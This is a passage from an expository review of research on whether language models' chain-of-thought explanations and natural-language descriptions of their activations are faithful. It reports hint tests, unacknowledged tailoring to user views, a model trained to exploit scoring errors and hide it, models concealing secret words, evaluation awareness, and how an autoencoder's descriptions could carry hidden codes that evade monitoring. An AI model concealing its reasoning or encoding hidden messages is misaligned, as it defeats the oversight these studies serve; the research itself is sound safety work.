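4. A classifier reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The test includes only responses in which the answer changed to the hinted option. Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases of influence. One kind of hint only moved the wrong option to first place and rarely worked. For the other five, the table gives the percentage of influenced responses that acknowledged the hint, according to two classifiers.

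| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then three model judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

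The large gap for the professor hint probably arises because a keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A chain of thought can name the professor and then present the answer as the model's own conclusion. The choice of classifier also changes how the models compare. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3 per cent of hints according to Claude and 98.9 per cent according to the other classifier, the highest score that classifier gave any of the 12 models.

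By Claude's judgments, the rates at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size had almost no relation to its score. Rates from different studies can't be compared to tell whether models have improved, because the results also depend on how each study was done. In the best-known earlier study, published in 2025 by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, while Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent. Young suggests that the higher rate comes from more explicit hints, a more generous classifier and possible updates to the model.

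How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less than those who can also read the chain of thought. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but a short final answer may omit all the reasoning, not just the hint.

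The third step of the test has another weakness, because an answer can change for reasons unrelated to the hint. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma from a prompt can change a model's output. If a model was about equally likely to give either of two answers, the extra text might shift it to the hinted one by accident, and there would be no influence from the hint for its chain of thought to mention. Running each question several times with and without the hint would help identify such cases.

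### Hints that arrive in emails and notes

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message. Language models working as agents also read emails, documents and browsing histories, which may reveal what the user would like to hear. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Clues to the user's views appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. They were either explicit (a summary of the views) or implicit (raw emails or notes from which the model had to infer them).

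The researchers required the chain of thought to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views, not just mention those views. All 15 models recorded such a decision more often for explicit clues than for implicit ones, and more often for clues in the user's message than for those from a tool. The gap between message and tool clues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

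They also calculated how often a model followed the user's views without recording the decision:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that match the user's views × (1 − share of those whose chain of thought records the decision)

Unrecorded adoption is the share of all answers that match the clue without recording the decision to adopt it. If half of the answers match and 60 per cent of those record the decision, unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. The rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for clues from a tool than for clues in the user's message. Instructing models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed this gap on seven models, but on four of them it did so mainly by increasing unrecorded adoption for clues in the user's message.

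Some of these cases may be coincidences. Each question had two opposing sides, and each scenario appeared with clues for both. Between 43 and 58 per cent of the answers matched the side that the clues suggested, but a model that picked sides at random would match about half the time. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the clues, which makes coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

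Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, was also tested on whether it could detect tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored case, it would rank them correctly about 71 to 73 per cent of the time. Providing the chain of thought as well as the answer improved this by only one or two percentage points when the clue was in the user's message, and had no clear effect when the clue came from a tool.

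Models seem to omit a hint from their reasoning less often when they have to work it out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) encodes hints in forms such as an arithmetic expression. For each of eleven models and each type of hint, no more than 30 per cent of responses followed the hint without mentioning it, even when the model could have decoded the hint without writing anything down.

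### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

An explanation can be accurate and still leave something out. In a second paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava use this point to object to hint tests. They argue that a network's computation is spread over many parts at once, so any account of it in sentences must omit some of it. An explanation that doesn't mention the hint might therefore be incomplete rather than false.

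In tests of three small models on commonsense and science questions, at least 80 per cent of the influenced responses failed the hint test. Another test, applied to these failures, replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, as it should if the text mattered. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of the responses that had failed the hint test passed this one, and in one setting 60 per cent did. A third test, also applied to the failures, altered the model's parameters so that it unlearned a single reasoning step. For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in at least half of the cases the test could assess.

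These results show that the text influenced the answer, but not that it described the influence correctly. Suppose a hint towards option B leads a model to write arguments for B, and those arguments then lead it to answer B. If the arguments don't mention the hint, a reader won't learn why they all favoured B. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's effect can pass through a chain of thought that never mentions it. Jacovi and Goldberg's dominant selector misleads people similarly, by choosing a word to support a decision it has already made.

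Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question, reasoning that a model that leaves out the hint only for brevity will sometimes mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90 per cent for one model and below 50 per cent for the other two. For hints in tags or visual marks, extra responses made little difference. The chance across 16 responses can be high even when a single response rarely mentions the hint. If each response has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent.

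Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful chain of thought can omit most of the computation. They require four things of it:

- **Causal relevance.** Changing a step should affect the conclusion.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion should result from the stated reasoning.
- **Completeness.** The text should include every critical cause.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning should follow appropriate standards, such as logic.

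The relevant condition in this dispute is completeness. If the hint caused the answer to change, it was critical to that answer, so an explanation that leaves it out omits something the reader needed to know. The omission is just as serious if the explanation is called incomplete instead of unfaithful, although the rest of the text may still be informative. Barez and colleagues similarly reply that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount is still dangerous.

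Their soundness condition is harder to defend. They concede that it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but still call all four conditions jointly necessary. If the film classifier could write "I rated this review positive because it names Spielberg", its explanation would be faithful because it reported the classifier's bad reasoning. Soundness is a standard for the model's reasoning, so including it in faithfulness makes faithfulness depend again on people's views of how the model ought to decide.

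The dispute matters because many researchers rely on chains of thought to reflect the model's actual computation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7 per cent did so. The share was 40 per cent among medical papers, though there were only 35 of those.

Researchers have little direct evidence of how closely a model's mention of a hint tracks the hint's influence on its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) estimates that influence by swapping the model's internal signals, and reports a correlation of 0.006 between mention and influence. The correlation came from only 30 responses, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.37.

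### Which steps in a chain of thought matter

The hint test gives one verdict for a whole response. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures the importance of each step in the reasoning, without adding anything to the prompt:

importance of a step = chance of the final answer after the step − chance of the final answer before it

The researchers estimated the chance of the original final answer at each point by cutting the chain of thought there, having the model continue 50 times, and counting how many continuations reached that answer. In one response to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check. This step had no effect on the chance of the final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52 to 94 per cent. A reader would have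 little reason to think that only one of the two sentences affected the chance of the final answer.

With fifty continuations and a true chance of 50 per cent, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a difference of 10 points between neighbouring steps could easily be noise. The researchers therefore looked for lasting shifts across the whole sequence. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95 per cent sure that it had moved the chance by more than 10 points.

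Most of the data came from small Qwen3 models answering 180 maths problems, ten times each. When the smallest model ran without its "thinking" mode, only about 2 per cent of steps were consequential. Thinking mode improved accuracy mainly by increasing the share of responses in which the correct answer was already likely from the first step, from 24 to 61 per cent. Much of the visible reasoning therefore came after the outcome was already probable.

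The researchers then tested whether other language models could pick out the consequential steps from the text. They gave some models, called judges, only instructions, and trained others, called critics, on measured examples. The scores in the table are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are higher when a model ranks consequential steps first. Precision is the share of the critics' top-ranked steps that were consequential. Even a perfect critic couldn't score 1.0 because the measured importance is itself an estimate, so the researchers also estimated the highest achievable score.

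| Measure | Wrong final answers | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' score | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, familiar datasets | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, new dataset | 0.55–0.72 | 0.18–0.29 |
| Ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.56 |

The critics reached roughly half of the ceiling on responses with wrong answers, but only 10 to 20 per cent of it on responses with right answers. Untrained judges did much worse. The best scored about a ninth of the ceiling on the familiar datasets and about a sixth on the new one.

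In wrong responses, the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer. A critic can learn to spot that step without understanding the reasoning, which may explain part of the difference between right and wrong answers. The right answers are also more interesting, because their consequential steps show where the model found the solution.

No people took part, so these results only show how much language models can infer from the text. Importance here also measures only how much a step raises the model's chance of reaching the right answer. A capable model evaluating a logical formula might reach the right answer from any point in its working, so no single step would raise that chance. A step that works out part of the formula would then have an importance of zero, even though a mistake there could have led to a wrong answer. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a step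 misdescribes the computation.

The researchers also applied their measure after giving the smallest model a hint. The model read 100 stories in which people described their own conduct, and the hint suggested that the narrator was not in the wrong. The model agreed with that verdict 37 per cent of the time without the hint and 95 per cent of the time with it. With the hint, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 per cent. In most hinted responses, no step made a measurable difference, even if it mentioned the hint. A response could therefore pass the hint test even though its answer was settled before the reasoning began.

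### Reasoning that helps models but not readers

Developers also use chains of thought to train smaller models. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether the reasoning that works best for this purpose is also the easiest to read. They used questions about which events overlapped in time, with the relevant facts supplied in a passage. They trained four models on the questions and correct answers, together with one of four kinds of reasoning:

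- original chains of thought from DeepSeek R1;
- short summaries of these by GPT-4o-mini;
- explanations of the R1 answers, also by GPT-4o-mini;
- correct reasoning assembled by a program from facts in the passage.

The R1 chains of thought gave the highest accuracy for all of the four models except Qwen3-8B. The program's reasoning was among the least useful for training. The researchers then recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of reasoning, and each person rated five examples on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper calls the results medians, though values such as 3.46 look more like averages.

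| Statement or question | R1 | Summaries | Explanations | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fits the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

People found R1's chains of thought the hardest to follow and by far the most tiring, even though they were the most useful for training. The contrast is strong, but it comes from a single dataset. The kinds of reasoning also differed in length, with summaries limited to 100 words, so R1's advantage may partly come from giving the models more text to learn from.

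Bhambri and colleagues present the ratings of the statements about gaps and about fitting the facts as measures of faithfulness, but these ratings measure apparent quality. Participants saw only a question, an answer and some reasoning, so they could judge whether the reasoning seemed complete and agreed with the passage, but not whether it showed how a model had reached the answer. The program's reasoning scored highest on both statements, although it didn't come from a language model and so couldn't have recorded a model's thinking. The study is good evidence that reasoning can be useful to a model and tiresome for people, but it doesn't test faithfulness in the sense of whether the reasoning matches the model's computation.

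### Training for faithfulness and legibility together

Training can improve faithfulness scores and readability at the same time. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a "speaker" model to write reasoning that other models could continue. They cut off its chain of thought after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its lines and gave each shortened version to three "listener" models, without the speaker's answer. The speaker received a reward each time a listener reached the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

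This made the speaker less accurate, so the researchers added a separate round of training on correct answers, leaving the reasoning text out of the calculation. The table compares this full method with other kinds of training for Qwen3-14B, using averages over four sets of reasoning problems.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Hints acknowledged (%) | Truncation score | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
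| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.429 | 93.2 |
| Listeners only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.483 | 94.7 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.389 | 91.1 |
| Acknowledging hints only | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.389 | Not reported |
| Full method | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.462 | 94.1 |

The truncation score is higher when the model needs more of its chain of thought to answer correctly. The full method scored better than the untrained model on all four measures. Training only for correct answers made the model more accurate but lowered every other score, which suggests that the usual way of training reasoning models may make their reasoning less faithful and less legible.

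Rewarding the model directly for acknowledging hints made it acknowledge many more of them, but lowered its truncation score and its score on a test that inserts mistakes into the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava had warned that developers might train models to pass hint tests instead of making the models' reasoning more faithful.

The joint gains are encouraging but small. Legibility rose by less than one point with the full method, and fell slightly on one of the four problem sets. A language model rated legibility, so the study doesn't show that people found the reasoning easier to read. Accuracy on the hardest set, which had 120 questions, rose by two percentage points, or two to three more correct answers.

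The reward may also favour legibility by design, because Sivakumaran and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that leads a listener to the speaker's conclusion. A listener can follow a clear argument to the right answer even if the speaker got there another way, so the hint, truncation and mistake tests, which the reward didn't target, are better evidence of faithfulness. Together with Bhambri and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that training on answers alone can produce reasoning that is hard to read, but that developers can partly correct this.

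### Explanations in a different language from the input

Companies often want explanations in English even when their customers write in another language. *Lost in Interpretation* tests whether explaining in English affects faithfulness. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B had to label texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali, copy the words that served as evidence, and write an explanation in either the text's language or English. The evidence stayed in the text's language, so the same erasure tests and overlap scores could be used in both cases.

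Three tasks, four languages and two models gave 24 comparisons. Asking for explanations in English changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point in any comparison, but comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24. Agreement with human rationales rose in 16 and fell in eight. The largest relative drop in comprehensiveness came when Qwen checked claims in Hindi. Removing the cited words changed its answer 57.9 per cent of the time when the explanation was in Hindi, but only 10.1 per cent when it was in English. Agreement rose from 0.197 to 0.243 in the same comparison.

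In one Hindi example, a woman took an umbrella because it was raining, and the model had to decide whether it followed that she used an umbrella because of the rain. When it explained its answer in Hindi, it cited both the rain and the umbrella, and masking those words changed the answer. When it explained its answer in English, it cited only the rain, and masking that did not change the answer. The paper uses this case to illustrate evidence that agrees with people but doesn't affect the answer. But agreement with people also fell, from 0.67 for the Hindi explanation to 0.50 for the English one, so the example illustrates only the loss of faithfulness.

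The pattern was different for hate speech, where agreement fell as often as it rose. In a Chinese example, the model cited a slur when it explained itself in Chinese, but in English it omitted the slur and cited more general hostility. The researchers suggest that slang and cultural references are lost when the language changes.

The researchers treat lower comprehensiveness together with higher sufficiency as a warning sign. But both changes would also occur if the request for English made the model less likely to change its answer, whichever words they removed. Masking the same number of random words would help separate these possibilities.

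The study also had bilingual annotators rate the written explanations from 1 to 5, without seeing the cited words, to check whether overlap scores reflect how convincing people find an explanation. The ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the overlap scores, so overlap is a reasonable but imperfect guide to plausibility in this setting.

### Proposals for evaluating self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual faithfulness tests suit language models badly because the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020 don't hold for them:

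- The **model assumption** links identical outputs to identical reasoning. But a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same prompt twice, so a single run proves little.
- The **prediction assumption** expects similar reasoning on similar inputs. But small changes in spacing or punctuation can alter a language model's answer, so researchers should measure this sensitivity separately.
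- The **linearity assumption** lets researchers remove words to see which ones mattered. But a language model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the input, and can still predict the sentiment of a review after every emotional word has gone.

The last objection is weaker than the other two. If removing the words an explanation cites doesn't change the answer, the test may have correctly exposed a false explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. The difficulty is that the answer might also stay the same because other words were enough to support it.

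For measuring plausibility, they also recommend recording the expertise of the people who rate explanations, because a patient may accept technical language in which a doctor would notice a mistake. For subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, they recommend comparing a self-explanation with several valid human explanations instead of one.

They mainly propose evaluating actionability, or whether an explanation helps people make better decisions and act on them. This is close to what Sun calls utility. For example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. It could also put the output of a more faithful but technical explanation method into plain language, provided someone checks the translation for errors.

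Herrewijnen and colleagues say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they also suggest treating self-explanations as arguments to assess rather than as accounts of the model's reasoning. Which view is right depends on what the explanation is used for. A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's test results, and a correct argument is useful even if the model reached the diagnosis some other way. A loan applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know what the lender's model actually used, and a well-argued but unfaithful explanation could lead her to contest the wrong thing.

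## Verbal descriptions of a model's internal states

Researchers can examine a language model's activations instead of relying on its self-explanations. Activations are lists of numbers that the model computes between reading its input and producing its output, with one list at each layer for every word or word fragment. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each list contains 3,584 numbers. A record of them would be exact but, like the film classifier's full table of weights, useless to most readers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders: Turning Claude's thoughts into text* (2026) presented a way to put activations into words.

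### Labels for features

An older method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks each activation into a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary that it learns. Training rewards it for rebuilding activations from only a few features, whether or not people can understand them. A person or another language model then looks at the texts in which each feature is most active and labels the feature with what they have in common. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to write the label from the feature's numbers, without seeing those texts.

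Researchers usually score a label by how well it predicts when the feature will be active in other texts. Suppose a feature in a network that reads film reviews responds to Spielberg's name. The label "praise for a film" could score well because the name often appears alongside praise, but it would fail on a collection of bad reviews of his films. As Šekrst and Geld note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the OpenAI researchers who first automated labelling warned that their score can't detect this kind of mistake. Even the correct label, "Spielberg's name", would describe only when the feature is active. The feature might raise the rating, help the network predict an actor's name or have no effect.

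### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary of features with ordinary English. Their method uses two adapted copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record one activation, h.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation. The researchers insert h into the prompt where the numbers for a single word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
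3. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description, without access to h, and produces an estimate of h.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between h and the estimate.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to better estimates. This works without anyone knowing what an activation means, so the researchers can train on as much text as their budget allows.

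They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the estimates / average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gave an error of 0.50 and the estimates had an error of 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) would be 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so descriptions of at most a few hundred words preserved most of the variation in the activations. But the score compares two lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether the description's claims are true.

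### Where the readability comes from

The reconstruction score does not require the description to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable in two other ways. In a warm start before the main training, both copies learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a text up to the point where the researchers recorded the activation and writes what a language model might be "thinking" there. During the main training, a penalty increases as the verbalizer's choice of words moves away from what it learned in the warm start.

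In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began writing garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. Even with both safeguards, writing quality declined steadily during training. Readability and reconstruction therefore have separate causes, and improving one can harm the other.

The warm start also affects whether the descriptions are true. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary summaries and another on summaries that Claude had tried to make entirely false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the claims in each verbalizer's descriptions were true of the text.

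| Summaries used in the warm start | Final FVE | True claims before main training | True claims after main training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two verbalizers have almost equal reconstruction scores, although one made true claims roughly ten times as often as the other. One likely reason is that Claude still quoted the last words of the text correctly when it invented everything else. An autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.67 when its warm start used only the final passage of each summary, which describes those last words.

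In another version, Zhang and Turner ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but the main training removed it within 100 steps. A sentence that never varies can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it takes up space in a short description. False claims can persist because they may vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can use.

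The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents. Zhang and Turner report much better figures for Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, where 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with only 24 per cent of claims about details. That autoencoder's FVE was 0.61, lower than theirs. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, an informal report on a single model, describes the opposite change, in which rewarding the verbalizer for accurate facts made its claims truer while preserving the information needed for reconstruction.

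### Identifying a state and describing it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that even a perfect reconstruction would not show that a description is faithful. Their example is a description that identifies a state by when it occurs (on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately") and then characterizes it by what it does (the model is deciding to soften bad news).

The reconstructor only has to identify which activation the description refers to. If the first part is enough for that, deleting the second part or replacing it with a false claim, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, doesn't change the score. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this is a limiting case, and that the extra words will often change the reconstructor's estimate of h. But the score then depends on whether those words move the estimate closer to h, and a false claim may do that as well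 as a true one.

Their second example comes from a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps a reader see how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would give both descriptions the same score.

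Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that reconstruction favours true claims. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true ones usually harmed the estimate more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewarded closeness to the subject. All the deleted claims were about the text the model had read, so the test didn't cover claims about what the model was doing.

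Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced specific claims with false alternatives and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2 per cent of them. The 2 per cent figure is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

### Whether readers can use the descriptions

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested what a reader can learn from an autoencoder's description. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model wrote short, true accounts of the topic and other aspects, then wrote false versions of each by changing one or two details. Another language model read the autoencoder's description of a single activation and had to pick out the true account.

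The score is the share of false accounts that the reader ranks below the true one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Readers can spot some false accounts without any evidence, so Denamganaï also measured the score when the reader saw a description from a different conversation. As in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the gain is the share of the possible improvement that was achieved, here measured from the score with the wrong description.

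The reader scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12 per cent. A reader given the conversation itself gained 99.7 per cent. When the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations, the reader scored 0.857 from the description alone. The descriptions therefore helped the reader identify the conversation but were poor evidence about its details. For Gemma-3-12B, another open model, the gain on altered details was 26 per cent.

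These details are still facts about the text. A second experiment tested descriptions of the model's own processing, using hints like those in the chain-of-thought tests. Readers had to judge whether a hint had caused the model's answer or the model would have given that answer anyway. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to the activation, could tell the two cases apart, so the activation contained the information. But the verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers gained at most 8 per cent from them. Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* similarly reports that descriptions can mention an influence without indicating whether it changed the outcome.

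### A private code that nobody can read

Šekrst and Geld also imagine a verbalizer that writes strings such as "bagh kel kel 35;; ibid spl baf". Each fragment stands for a direction in activation space, and the reconstructor has learned to decode it. Reconstruction could be perfect even though no person could understand the strings.

They present this as the reverse of a convincing but unfaithful explanation. By their own argument, though, the perfect score shows only that the string identifies the activation, not that it describes what the activation does. The code clearly shows that perfect reconstruction is possible without human interpretability, but it is a less clear example of a faithful explanation that nobody can read.

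A code could also look like ordinary English. Suppose that a verbalizer swapped "Texas" and "California" in everything it wrote, and its reconstructor swapped them back before reading. People would learn the wrong state, but every estimate would stay the same. Denamganaï proves this for any reversible substitution. If V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and s the substitution, then

R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

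so no score that depends only on the reconstruction can detect the change. The proof doesn't show that real autoencoders develop such codes, and a warm start in plain English makes a wholesale swap unlikely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. A code that depended on exact wording or order should have stopped working, but the scores fell only slightly. Dingeto, however, found codes in small artificial tasks where the true content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor that read the same descriptions relied on the false wording much less but still used the true claims. The codes were normal words in fluent sentences, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect them.

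### Findings that other methods confirmed

The developers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes, treating these as hypotheses and checking them by other means, rather than taking the reconstruction score as proof.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. In another case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature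 contributed to an output, supported this.

The researchers also gave automated auditors a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known errors in the system that scored its responses and to hide that it did so. Auditors with an autoencoder could find the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it might have relied on what it had already learned about those errors instead of reading them from the activation. But descriptions from autoencoders for a later layer didn't mention the scoring system, which suggests the activation mattered.

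In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They described how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and recovered the word in most cases. This is good evidence that descriptions can reveal hidden content, though naming the word doesn't explain how the model uses it.

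### What an intervention test adds

An intervention test changes an internal state and checks whether the model's output changes as the description predicts. In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento", as expected if it uses this feature to determine which US state's capital to name. The same approach could distinguish between the two accounts of the "sorry" state. If the state softens bad news, suppressing it should make the model blunter, but the claim about social class gives no reason to expect that.

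Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to make such changes. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the second line began, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two estimates to the model's activation:

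new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × d / ‖d‖

where d is the difference, ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector, and α sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and the change succeeded about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the estimate from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the planning of rhymes.

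The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. The result is fragile, since the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers couldn't reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public service.

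Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief that influenced the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but question whether it is a belief. The added numbers encode the edit, so the model may respond as if its prompt had said that even numbers were penalized. The same change would have the same effect whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

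The same uncertainty applies to the claim that Opus 4.6 sometimes knows it is being tested without saying so. Descriptions of its internal states referred to testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Strengthening the model's internal representation of being tested also made these references more frequent, and weakening it made them less frequent. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the results would have been the same if the internal state had tracked only how artificial a prompt looked.

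They propose testing a sample of characterizing claims automatically. Researchers would edit each claim and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the two estimates were the same, they would mark the claim as unverified. Otherwise, they would add the difference between the estimates to the model's activation and check whether the output changed as the claim predicts. This would take less work than tracing each computation by hand, but it requires a claim precise enough to predict a particular change. "The model is deciding to soften bad news" meets that requirement more easily than "the model suspects a test", because suspecting a test could lead to many kinds of behaviour.
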